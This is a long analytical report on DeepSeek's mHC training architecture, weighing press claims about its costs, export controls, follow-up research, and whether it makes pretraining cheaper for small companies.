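Two weeks later the South China Morning Post asked Zhang Ruiwang, a systems architect in Beijing, about DeepSeek's recent papers. Zhang thought the company wanted to prove that better infrastructure could make models more efficient and more capable, which would help Chinese developers who were short of chips and capital. The article, which The Star reprinted, also covered Engram, a "conditional memory" technique that DeepSeek had published that week. Engram is meant to let engineers add many more parameters than an AI chip's fast memory would otherwise allow.

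This reading makes most sense for a lab that can't buy more chips. It can't lower its loss simply by training a bigger model, so it has to get more out of the hardware it has. To such a lab, a better model is worth the small increase in training time that mHC requires.

Still, the shortage explains less about the method than Bloomberg implied. *mHC* doesn't mention export controls. It aims to fix an instability in HC that would trouble a lab with any number of chips, and its solution uses slightly more computation than an ordinary model. Engram is a better example of design under scarcity because it addresses a hardware limit directly. Researchers who face no export controls have also tried to widen the residual stream. DeepSeek's survey of earlier work includes one example, the Residual Matrix Transformer, by Mak and Flanigan of the University of California, Santa Cruz.

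Beijing was also partly responsible for the shortage. In early 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and similar firms had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, worth over $50 billion. The H200 is still powerful, but China was blocking the deliveries. Reuters had reported that customs officials had instructions to tell Chinese companies not to buy it. DW noted that China's leaders were prioritizing self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

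### Whether export controls speed up Chinese AI

The news site Implicator went further than Bloomberg and suggested that export controls may speed up Chinese progress. A chip shortage could push labs to find efficient methods that better-supplied competitors have no urgent reason to look for. Chinese labs would benefit overall, though, only if those methods helped them more than the shortage held them back.

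The most promising evidence for Implicator's view came from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that its Kimi K3 model drew attention in July 2026 for approaching the performance of leading US systems with comparatively limited computing resources. But efficient design may not have been the main reason. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models, and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model by training K3 on Fable's outputs (The Next Web, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

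Whatever the truth about K3, Moonshot still wanted more chips after its success with limited resources. It was soon planning a much larger model, Kimi K4, and looking for more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. The technology commentator Michael Parekh argued that Chinese companies had stayed close to the US frontier by relying on American technology: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of US models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described how Washington and the US labs moved against all three in November 2026.

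Events that month came close to testing Implicator's claim. The US announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, as The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expected this to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The next day, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors.

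These are forecasts, and The Business Times relied on unnamed sources. A company that wants looser rules also has a reason to exaggerate the damage. Even so, Moonshot expected tighter limits to slow it down, at least in the short run.

In the longer term, Chinese labs might replace Nvidia's chips with domestic ones, mainly from Huawei. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They worked out each building's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

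SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. The Horinger estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even at the top of that range, Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) combined the performance of each company's chips with the number produced and found that Huawei's total output would provide roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia's. They expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030, but think export controls will probably keep the company from catching up.

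In December 2026, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Using Huawei's chips for inference could free Nvidia chips for pretraining, but it doesn't show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's in pretraining.

Magic's fiftyfold saving in compute suggests that better design could make up for a gap this large. But Magic is an American company, and labs with plenty of chips can use efficient methods too, including mHC and others that DeepSeek has published. Scarcity may well have steered Chinese researchers towards efficiency, as Bloomberg suggested. Implicator's claim holds only if that efficiency outweighs the lost compute, and most of the evidence from late 2026 suggests that it doesn't.

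### R2, V4 or neither

Chip shortages had also disrupted DeepSeek's plans for R2, the expected successor to R1. Observers had expected R2 in mid-2025, but The Information reported that June that DeepSeek had postponed it because Liang was unhappy with its performance, and that a lack of advanced chips had complicated the launch. Business Insider's *China's DeepSeek kicked off 2026 with a new AI training method* mentioned this history in discussing whether the mHC paper meant that the next model was close.

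Florian Brand, a PhD researcher at Trier University, thought DeepSeek's papers often showed what was coming in its models. His comment appeared in an article by the cryptocurrency site Blockonomi, which drew on the South China Morning Post's reporting and which MEXC republished as *DeepSeek Introduces mHC Architecture to Improve Large Model Training*. As a more specific clue, Blockonomi reported that Liang had uploaded the mHC paper himself, as he had with papers on R1 and V3, while other researchers usually uploaded work less closely tied to products.

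Brand's view had good precedent. DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, in its DeepSeekMath paper in February 2024, nearly a year before it released R1. A DeepSeek paper could therefore reveal a technique for a future model but give little evidence of when the model would arrive. This made the mHC paper weak support for the common expectation of a launch around the Spring Festival in February 2026. DeepSeek declined to comment when the South China Morning Post asked about reports that V4 would come out then.

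Analysts disagreed about which model would use the method. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the technology consultancy Omdia, told Business Insider that DeepSeek would "definitely" put the new architecture into its next model. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research doubted that DeepSeek would release a separate R2. DeepSeek had already built R1 updates into V3, so she thought mHC was more likely to become the backbone of V4. Scollon told readers of The Peak that DeepSeek had probably already used mHC to train R2.

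Su and Sun were both right, since DeepSeek went on to use mHC in V4. Sun's forecast was more impressive because she had considered how DeepSeek was organising its models, while much of the press assumed the next one would be called R2.

Expectations of the next model's impact also varied. Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu of Bloomberg Intelligence thought R2 could "upend the global AI sector again". According to The Star, they noted that low-cost Chinese models held two of the top 15 places in LiveBench's ranking of language models. That showed Chinese companies were competitive, but it was weak evidence that R2 would cause another upheaval. Zhang did not expect DeepSeek to stun the world a second time. He thought it would matter more that a Chinese company was making new advances available to everyone.

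Scollon raised the possibility of another panic among technology investors but noted that tech stocks had recovered after R1 because investors came to believe that cheaper AI would increase demand. If they still believed this, an efficient new model might not frighten them.

### Langlais on the "actual flex"

Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the French AI start-up Pleias, was more impressed by the engineering than by the mathematics. He said the "actual flex" was that DeepSeek could re-engineer its whole training environment around an experimental idea. Sun similarly told Business Insider that the paper was a statement of DeepSeek's internal capabilities, showing that the company could combine "rapid experimentation with highly unconventional research ideas".

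The infrastructure section of *mHC* strongly supports this view. Four residual streams add little arithmetic but a lot of data for the chips to read, store and pass on. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with each of these three problems separately.

DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom kernels to reduce memory reads and writes. One change was to the normalisation that the model performs before it calculates its mixing weights. Normally, the model would divide every number in the four streams by a common factor and then multiply the results by a table of learned weights. The engineers moved the division after the multiplication, which gives the same answer but leaves only 24 numbers to divide for each token, instead of 28,672 in a model as wide as V4-Pro. They also put all 20 rounds of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm into a single kernel, which recalculates the intermediate tables on the chip during the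 backward pass instead of fetching them from memory.

Storage was a harder problem because the backward pass needs many of the values from the forward pass, and wider streams mean more of them. DeepSeek therefore divides the stack into blocks, stores the streams only where they enter each block, and recalculates the rest when needed. It also stores every sublayer's output to avoid repeating the compute-heavy attention and MoE calculations.

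The size of the blocks involves a trade-off. Small blocks mean many saved inputs, while large ones mean a lot of temporary data when the model rebuilds a block. If n is the number of streams, L the number of sublayers and B the number of sublayers in a block, the memory required per token, in multiples of the width of one stream, is

n × L/B + (n + 2) × B

With four streams and the 27B model's 60 sublayers, this gives:

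| Sublayers per block | Saved inputs | Temporary data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 6 | 246 |
| 6 | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| 60 | 4 | 360 | 364 |

The total is lowest when B is about √(nL/(n + 2)), or 6.3 here. Without recalculation, the model would have to hold 360 units throughout, so blocks of six save nearly four fifths of this memory. In practice, DeepSeek matched its blocks to how it splits a model across chips, and found that the resulting block size was usually close to the best one.

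The remaining problem was communication between chips. In pipeline parallelism, different groups of chips hold different layers of the model and pass their results along. With four streams, they have to pass along four times as much data, and chips may sit idle while they wait for it. DeepSeek had already developed DualPipe for V3, a schedule that lets chips calculate and communicate at the same time. For mHC, its engineers put some of the new kernels in a separate high-priority queue so that they wouldn't hold up communication. They also avoided long-running kernels in the attention layers so that more urgent work could interrupt those layers.

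None of this fits Blockonomi's description of mHC as a method that works with "minimal infrastructure adjustments". The manifold constraint keeps training stable, while the kernels and the recalculation reduce memory overhead. Blockonomi wrongly attributed that reduction to the constraint.

Langlais had good grounds for admiring this work, but the paper doesn't show how much time it saved, because DeepSeek reported the increase in training time with the optimisations but not without them. The engineering also makes the method harder to copy. Guo Song, the Hong Kong professor who had doubts about running mHC on mobile hardware, worried that its infrastructure might also be too advanced for smaller research institutions.

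### How new the research was

Song Linqi, who had compared HC to a multi-lane expressway, described mHC in Cryptopolitan's article on MEXC as the continuation of an existing idea and typical of how DeepSeek builds on other companies' work. SiliconANGLE also noted that others had tried to improve residual connections before DeepSeek, with mixed results.

DeepSeek's researchers would probably agree, since they call mHC an extension of HC. Sun's phrase "striking breakthrough" fits the combination of a stable method and an efficient way to run it better than it fits the underlying idea.

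Guo's suggestion that the paper might mark a turn towards models built from theory and Song's view can both be partly right, though they seem to conflict. The change to HC is small, but DeepSeek's researchers found it by identifying the mathematical property the mixing tables had lost and choosing a set of tables that would restore it. They proposed that other researchers try different constraints for different purposes, and hoped to revive interest in how a model's layers connect.

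Yang and Gao's mHC-lite was an early example of such follow-up work. It supports Su's prediction that other researchers would develop their own versions, although Su was thinking of rival labs. But one paper and its follow-ups can't establish a wider change in how people design models. Much of mHC's success also came from practical engineering that couldn't be derived from a theorem.

Researchers' practical concerns were mostly about how limited the tests were. Besides Guo's doubts about frontier models, Cryptopolitan noted that DeepSeek had tried only four streams in its 27B model. Both objections were fair in January 2026.

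Business Insider ended its article by questioning whether DeepSeek could reach enough users. Its writer Alistair Barr had observed in June 2025 that an update to R1 attracted little interest in the technology industry. He argued that distribution matters and that DeepSeek lacked the reach of OpenAI and Google, especially in Western markets. On this view, even a much better model might have little effect.

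Barr's argument applies most clearly to chatbots, where OpenAI and Google already have large audiences. Open weights let DeepSeek's models reach people who never visit its app, because developers can build the models into their own products. Su called this kind of openness "a strategic advantage and key differentiator". Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported that by July 2026 Chinese open-weight models were gaining enough adoption overseas to cause concern in Washington. The debate Feng described began with Moonshot's model, so it is better evidence that Chinese models could reach Western users than that DeepSeek had overcome its own disadvantage.

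## Whether mHC makes pretraining cheaper

Claims about mHC's effect on the cost of training ranged from a small increase to a clear saving. DeepSeek's researchers reported that it increased training time by 6.7%. In its headline *DeepSeek researchers detail a new mHC architecture*, which linked to the South China Morning Post's story, Techmeme stated that mHC scaled "without adding significant computational burden". Bloomberg, in an article that The Star ran, credited the researchers with a design for "reducing the computational and energy demands" of training. IBM's Think used its headline to ask whether DeepSeek had just made training cheap, and quoted Chris Hay on getting more from each pretraining dollar.

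| Source | Claim about cost | Support in DeepSeek's results |
|---|---|---|
| *mHC* | 6.7% more training time with four streams | Measured on DeepSeek's own training system |
| Techmeme, on the South China Morning Post's story | No significant computational burden | Good for arithmetic, debatable for time |
| Bloomberg, in The Star | Lower computational and energy demands | None |
| IBM Think | More from each dollar, perhaps cheap training | Good for quality per dollar, none for a smaller bill |

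Bloomberg's version has the least support. DeepSeek's researchers gave no figures for electricity, and the only energy they discussed was "signal energy", the strength of the signal passing through the layers. Running the same chips for 6.7% longer would normally use more electricity. The researchers cut memory traffic and storage relative to an unoptimised version of HC, but an ordinary model needs less of both than mHC does.

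A developer who adds mHC to a planned training run needs the same chips for slightly longer. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Signals Next AI Model Direction With New Training Research* connected mHC with training better models "without relying on massive, high-cost computing infrastructure".

mHC could still save money by reducing the cost of each training step, the compute needed to reach a given quality, or the number of runs that fail.

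### The cost of each step

mHC makes each step more expensive. DeepSeek trained all three versions of its 27B model for 50,000 steps of about 5.2 million tokens each, so mHC didn't reduce the number of steps to make up for slower ones.

The researchers did not specify the baseline for the 6.7% overhead. The natural reading is that they meant an ordinary model, because they tied the figure to using four streams. Yang and Gao took the baseline to be HC, which would make mHC's overhead relative to an ordinary model higher than 6.7%.

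Very little of the increase in training time comes from extra arithmetic. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, estimated that mHC adds 0.66% to the training arithmetic of an 18B MoE model and 0.60% to that of a 28B one. Techmeme's headline was accurate if "computational burden" means arithmetic. But developers pay for chips by the hour, and the percentage increase in training time is about ten times the increase in arithmetic.

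### Compute for the same quality

mHC makes each training step more expensive, but it could still lower the total cost of pretraining if the model learns enough more from each step. DeepSeek did not measure how much longer an ordinary model would have to train to match one with mHC, but this can be roughly estimated from a scaling law.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

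L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the training loss. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann's group estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

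With the 4.14 billion active parameters and 262 billion training tokens of DeepSeek's 27B model, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.218 + 0.261 = 2.169

Suppose the baseline had to make up mHC's 0.021 advantage in loss with more data alone. Its data term would have to fall from 0.261 to 0.240, and the number of tokens would have to rise by a factor of

(0.261 / 0.240)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.35

The baseline would need about 354 billion tokens instead of 262 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the baseline would need about 35% more compute. If the developer enlarged the model and the dataset together, the increase would be almost the same, 34%.

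The mHC run takes 6.7% longer, which lowers the ratio from 1.35 to about 1.26 (1.35 / 1.067). By this estimate, training an ordinary model to mHC's quality would cost about a quarter more than using mHC.

A developer who only wanted the baseline's quality could instead shorten the mHC run. If the gap stayed at 0.021, about 199 billion tokens would be enough, and the run would take about 81% as long as the baseline's. The developer would have to plan this from the start, because a run that stopped early would miss part of the noticeable drop in loss that usually comes when the learning rate is lowered. DeepSeek lowered this rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, after 80% and again after 90% of its run.

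These numbers are an illustration. Hoffmann's group fitted the constants to models with a different design, trained on different text, and the result is sensitive to them. The table changes only b:

| Value of b | Loss from limited data | Extra compute for the baseline | After allowing for the 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.441 | 21% | 13% |
| 0.28 | 0.261 | 35% | 26% |
| 0.30 | 0.154 | 63% | 53% |

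When less of the loss comes from limited data, lowering the loss by another 0.021 takes a larger increase in data. A real refit would change B along with b, so the uncertainty is probably smaller than the table shows. It's also unclear whether N should be the 4.14 billion active parameters or all 27 billion. This doesn't matter if the developer adds only data, but if the model grows too, using all 27 billion raises the estimate from 34% to 47%.

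The same formula suggests that mHC could remain useful in much larger runs even if its advantage in loss shrank. With ten times as much data, a loss gap of 0.021 would be equivalent to training on 81% more tokens. Half that gap would be equivalent to about 33% more, nearly the same as in DeepSeek's 27B run. This makes the slight shrinkage DeepSeek saw between 3B and 27B less worrying, though the calculation doesn't show what would happen at ten times the scale.

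### Measurements from 2026

Later in 2026, Qin and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu measured how much compute mHC saves, which the scaling law can only estimate. They trained MoE models in four sizes, from about 2.2B to 17.4B parameters, with ordinary residual connections, mHC and two other designs. They used the same number of tokens for every design at each size, then fitted a curve of loss against compute for each design. On average, the ordinary model needed 1.30 times as much compute as mHC to reach the same loss.

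*xHC* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a July paper by an overlapping team, had reported a similar result. It found that the ordinary model needed 1.50 times as much compute as the paper's own method, and that mHC needed 1.19 times as much. These figures imply that the ordinary model needed about 1.26 times as much compute as mHC.

Both comparisons measure arithmetic rather than time. If mHC's steps took 6.7% longer, as in DeepSeek's system, the ordinary model would need about 19% to 23% more training time than mHC to reach the same loss, so mHC would save roughly a sixth of the time. That is a little less than the illustration suggests, but close enough to make a real saving plausible.

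The two studies share authors and probably much of their code, so they aren't fully independent confirmations. The researchers were promoting alternatives to mHC, so they had no reason to exaggerate its advantage over an ordinary model, but they may have put more effort into tuning their own designs.

Qin and colleagues also trained larger models for their main comparison. At 18B, mHC lowered the final training loss from 1.799 to 1.776, a reduction of 0.023, close to DeepSeek's 0.021. Average scores on 12 benchmarks rose by 4.2 points at 18B and 2.8 points at 28B, but mHC scored below the ordinary model at both sizes on HumanEval, a programming test.

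Results for smaller models are more mixed. *KromHC* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Imperial College London, compared mHC with ordinary connections in models of about 60M and 186M parameters. In the larger model, mHC's training loss was only 0.007 lower. In the smaller one it was 0.003 higher, though mHC did slightly better on held-out text. Yang and Gao had found much larger gains in models of a similar size. Developers therefore can't assume a saving of a sixth without testing mHC on their own model.

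By October, mHC also had a competitor for saving compute in Attention Residuals, which Moonshot had introduced and used in Kimi K3. Each layer takes a weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs instead of adding them up equally, and the weights depend on what those outputs contain. A version that uses fewer resources groups the layers into about eight blocks and keeps one summary of each.

In experiments by Qin and colleagues, the ordinary model needed 1.35 times as much compute as Attention Residuals and 1.58 times as much as their own extension of Attention Residuals. If those results hold in other settings, mHC makes training cheaper but is no longer the best way to do so.

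### Memory traffic

A team gets the saving only if it can run mHC quickly, and memory traffic is the main obstacle. If C is the width of one stream, unoptimised HC with four streams moves this many values per token at each sublayer in the forward pass:

| Operation | Values read | Values written |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the mixing weights | 4C | Almost none |
| Apply the pre mapping | 4C | C |
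| Apply the post mapping | C | 4C |
| Apply the residual mapping | 4C | 4C |
| Add the results together | 8C | 4C |
| **Total for HC** | **21C** | **13C** |
| **Ordinary residual connection** | **2C** | **C** |

Much of this traffic is avoidable, because an unoptimised program writes the mixed streams to memory and immediately reads them back to add the sublayer's output. DeepSeek's combined kernel skips that extra write and read, reducing the total from 34C to about 18C, which is still six times the traffic of an ordinary residual connection.

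A rough calculation shows how a method that adds less than 1% to the arithmetic can noticeably slow training through memory traffic. In DeepSeek's 27B model, C is 2,560 and each value in the streams takes two bytes, so 34C across 60 sublayers comes to about 10.4 megabytes per token. On a hypothetical chip that can move 3 trillion bytes and perform 400 trillion operations each second, the model's roughly 8 billion operations per token would take about 21 microseconds. The memory traffic would add more than 3 microseconds, or about 15% over an ordinary model. With 18C, the increase falls to about 7%. The calculation ignores the backward pass and any overlap between tasks.

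A simple implementation could be far slower than this, because chips also take time to start each small operation. Each Sinkhorn-Knopp round has four steps, two for the columns and two for the rows. DeepSeek runs all 20 rounds in a single kernel. Without it, they would take 80 separate operations at every sublayer, or 4,800 in one forward pass through DeepSeek's 27B model.

Attention Residuals show how much a change to the architecture can slow training. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that training with Attention Residuals ran at 20% to 50% of the ordinary speed before the researchers wrote special kernels, and at 55% to 88% afterwards. Qin and colleagues estimated that the method adds just 0.10% to the training arithmetic of their 18B and 28B models. A method that reached the same loss with 1.35 times less compute would still take longer to train if it ran at 55% of the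 ordinary speed.

Qin's result implies that mHC breaks even when its training steps are about 30% slower than an ordinary model's. DeepSeek's 6.7% slowdown is well below that. A plain implementation could easily exceed it, in which case mHC would improve the model but raise the cost of reaching any given level of quality.

Published comparisons of memory traffic can be unfair to mHC. Qin and colleagues list 34C for mHC, 21.5C for their own method and 5.5C for the block version of Attention Residuals. Their figure for mHC leaves out DeepSeek's combined kernel, but the figure for their own method assumes combined operations. With DeepSeek's kernel, mHC moves about 18C, slightly less than their method. The block version of Attention Residuals still moves much less data than either.

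### Replacing the 20 rounds

Several teams tried to make mHC easier to run by removing the Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds. Yang and Gao's mHC-lite, the version built from reshufflings of the streams, needs only standard operations. Yang and Gao timed a model of about 120M parameters on eight Nvidia A100 chips and found that mHC-lite, without special kernels, trained faster than HC.

mHC-lite also trained faster than mHC, but DeepSeek's kernels weren't public at the time. Yang and Gao therefore had to write their own version of mHC in PyTorch, a common programming framework, and they acknowledged that it might be slower than DeepSeek's. Their result shows that mHC-lite is a better choice for a team without custom kernels, but not that DeepSeek would have saved time by using it.

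The weakness of mHC-lite is that the number of reshufflings grows rapidly as streams are added, from 24 for four streams to 40,320 for eight. Zhou and colleagues designed KromHC to avoid this by building a large table out of small ones. For four streams, it uses two 2×2 tables. If one has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the other has (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the model multiplies each entry of the first by the whole second table. The top row of the result is (0.72, 0.18, 0.08, 0.02), which sums to exactly 1, as do all the other rows and columns.

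KromHC needs fewer parameters because only two numbers determine its four-by-four table. In the 186M model it added about 0.96 million parameters, compared with 1.84 million for mHC and 2.43 million for mHC-lite. But the saving over mHC is only about 0.5% of the whole model, so it would have little effect on the cost of training with four streams. KromHC's table is also less flexible, since a general doubly stochastic table of that size has nine numbers that can vary independently. This did little visible harm in the 186M model, where training loss was 2.966 for KromHC, 2.964 for mHC and 2.972 for mHC-lite.

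Zhou and colleagues also measured the error that remains after 20 rounds. Over 24 sublayers, the column sums of mHC's combined table were off by about 0.05 on average. Yang and Gao reported a much larger error of 220%, but that was the worst case among many tokens. An average error of 5% seems unlikely to ruin a training run, though rare large errors could still cause trouble in a much deeper model.

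Memory is another possible cost of the rounds. Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks*, replaced them with an exact calculation of the nearest doubly stochastic table. They tested it in an image-recognition model with eight streams:

| Method | Peak memory |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 64,190 MB |
| Sinkhorn-Knopp, 20 rounds | 72,246 MB |
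| Sinkhorn-Knopp, 30 rounds | 75,786 MB |

The 20 rounds used about 13% more memory than the exact calculation, because the program stored the result of every round for the backward pass. The exact calculation also gave a slightly lower loss. DeepSeek's own runs would avoid most of the extra memory use, since its kernel doesn't store the intermediate tables. For anyone using a standard implementation, the extra 8 gigabytes could force a smaller batch or more recalculation.

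Adding streams to mHC also takes a lot of compute for little improvement. *xHC* reports that going from four streams to 16 in a 2.5B MoE model lowered the loss by only 0.006 and increased training arithmetic by 32%. With 16 streams, the model calculates 16 times as many numbers for the residual mapping, from an input four times as wide, so that part of the work grows 64-fold. The method *xHC* proposes updates only four of the 16 streams at each sublayer. Expanding it from four streams to 16 lowered the loss by 0.012 with 4% more arithmetic. But this method moved 73.5C through memory at each sublayer, and the researchers had to develop a second version to reduce this to 40C.

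### Failed runs

mHC could also save money by preventing training runs from failing, but that depends on what the developer would have used instead. The instability that DeepSeek fixed came from HC's unconstrained mixing tables, and an ordinary residual model doesn't have any. In DeepSeek's 27B comparison, the gradients of the mHC model were about as stable as the baseline's. A developer moving from ordinary connections to mHC therefore shouldn't expect fewer failures.

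A developer who was already planning to use HC has more to gain from mHC. The loss in DeepSeek's HC run jumped around step 12,000 of 50,000. If the engineers had restarted the run then, they would have wasted 24% of its budget, several times mHC's 6.7% overhead. But they completed it, so even in DeepSeek's own example the constraint only removed a risk of failure.

Using several residual streams may sometimes make training smoother than using an ordinary residual connection, as ByteDance's 7B runs suggested. DeepSeek's results don't show this benefit for mHC, and it would take many repeated runs to establish how often either design fails.

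### Spending after mHC

A saving of around a sixth is valuable, but much smaller than the change Constellation Research had in mind when it predicted the end of the "muscle head" era. The largest technology companies have instead raised their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put Amazon's plans for the year at about $220 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025.

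Capital spending is an imperfect measure of how heavily companies rely on compute for pretraining, because it also covers buildings, chips for running finished models and equipment for ordinary cloud services. Companies also committed to some of it long before DeepSeek published mHC. But if more efficient methods had been replacing large amounts of compute, these companies would have had little reason to raise their budgets so sharply.

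The scaling law helps explain why better methods don't lead to smaller budgets. With Hoffmann's constants, if a lab divides its compute sensibly between model size and data, the reducible part of its loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. If a new method makes all of the lab's compute 1.3 times as effective, the next dollar still buys about 96% as much improvement as before. A lab that valued each reduction in loss equally, and had been spending until another dollar wasn't worth it, would cut its budget by only about 3%.

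A modest rise in demand for better models would more than offset that cut. Rivals can adopt a published method such as mHC too, so a lab that wants to stay ahead still needs more chips or a better, unpublished method.

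## Whether mHC lets smaller companies train their own models

Most small companies want a language model that suits their business at a price they can pay, and IBM's Think expected mHC to help. According to its January article, reposted in asapdba's *DeepSeek’s new architecture and why it matters* (2026), mHC makes pretraining cheaper and so "unlocks the power of LLMs to smaller companies and individual developers". Gülen (2026) similarly wrote on the technology site Dataconomy, in *DeepSeek introduces Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for R2*, that mHC made it practical to train highly complex models even with limited resources.

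The best argument for this view is that DeepSeek gave the method away. Chris Hay told Think he appreciated how the company's researchers publish their innovations and let people try them, "and then they bring the whole field along with them". Yang and Gao followed with their mHC-lite paper, dated 12 January, less than two weeks after DeepSeek posted its own, and they published their code too. A small company can use either method without paying for the research behind it.

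The claim is hard to judge because Think's article starts with the cost of pretraining and ends with a different subject, smaller organisations getting easier access to powerful foundation models. A company can pretrain a large model, pretrain a small one, adapt an existing model, or download one and run it, and mHC matters to a different degree in each case.

### Pretraining a large model

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test because its final training run cost about $5.6 million, which is cheap for such a capable model. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster, at about $2 per chip-hour.

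V3 had ordinary residual connections, so mHC might have made it cheaper. Experiments from 2026 suggest a saving of roughly a sixth of the training time. A fifth is a little more generous and keeps the sum simple:

$5.6 million × 0.8 = $4.48 million

The saving is $1.12 million and about 11 days. Any small company would welcome that, but only those with between $4.5 million and $5.6 million to spend would need it to afford the run.

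The final run is also only part of the cost. Inverse noted that DeepSeek admitted its figure left out some costs. On a podcast from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, one speaker warned against comparing V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with the roughly 39 million that Meta reported for Llama, because Meta's number was cumulative and DeepSeek's covered only the last run. A company starting from scratch would also have to pay for staff, data, and the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one.

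mHC should make the experiments cheaper as well, since they are training runs too. It does nothing for salaries or data. In the table below, only the $5.6 million is a reported figure. The other costs are invented, with staff at 40 people costing $250,000 each for a year.

| Cost | Without mHC | With mHC |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $5.6 million | $4.5 million |
| Experiments and failed runs | $5.6 million | $4.5 million |
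| Staff | $10 million | $10 million |
| Data | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Total** | **$23.2 million** | **$21.0 million** |

Cutting the computing cost by a fifth would cut the project's total cost by about a tenth. A company with a larger payroll or fewer experiments would save a smaller share.

The table is for a company that rents its chips, but High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s and spent roughly $180 million on two data centres by mid-2022, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. At most, part of that spending belongs in the cost of V3, which DeepSeek trained later on different chips. High-Flyer also had years of practice in running large clusters, which a company renting its first cluster would lack.

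Talent is a related problem. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wrote in Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek had disproved the assumption that only a handful of companies had the talent to build cutting-edge AI. DeepSeek showed that it had the talent itself, but the mHC paper is not much evidence that many other companies do, because the work involved custom kernels and rearranged traffic between chips.

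Even DeepSeek eventually looked for outside money. Cunningham writes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that the company held its first funding round for institutional investors in July 2026.

A saving would have to be several times larger than mHC's to change who can pretrain a large model. Magic achieved one that large when it matched V4-Pro's base model for $0.5 million, less than a tenth of the cost of V3's final run. Many start-ups could afford that, at least if they already have the people, but mHC contributed little to Magic's saving.

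### Pretraining a small model

Individual developers could pretrain small models long before mHC. Yang and Gao's experiments show how little it costs. Their largest model had about 0.36 billion parameters, and they trained it on 1.3 billion tokens using one machine with eight A100 chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed

6 × 0.36 billion × 1.3 billion ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

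If the chips reached 40% of their rated speed, that would take about 47 minutes and cost around $13 at $2 per chip-hour. Inefficient code might triple the bill. Even then, cutting it by a fifth would save only a few dollars, so cost wasn't stopping anyone from training a model like this.

A small model that a business might use would cost more to train. At the same speed and price, a 3B model in which every parameter is active would need about 40,000 chip-hours for a trillion tokens, or $80,000. Saving a fifth of that would be worth $16,000. An engineer on $200,000 a year earns about that much in a month, so mHC would save money only if the engineer could get it working properly in less time. A company that trained several such models would have more reason to use mHC.

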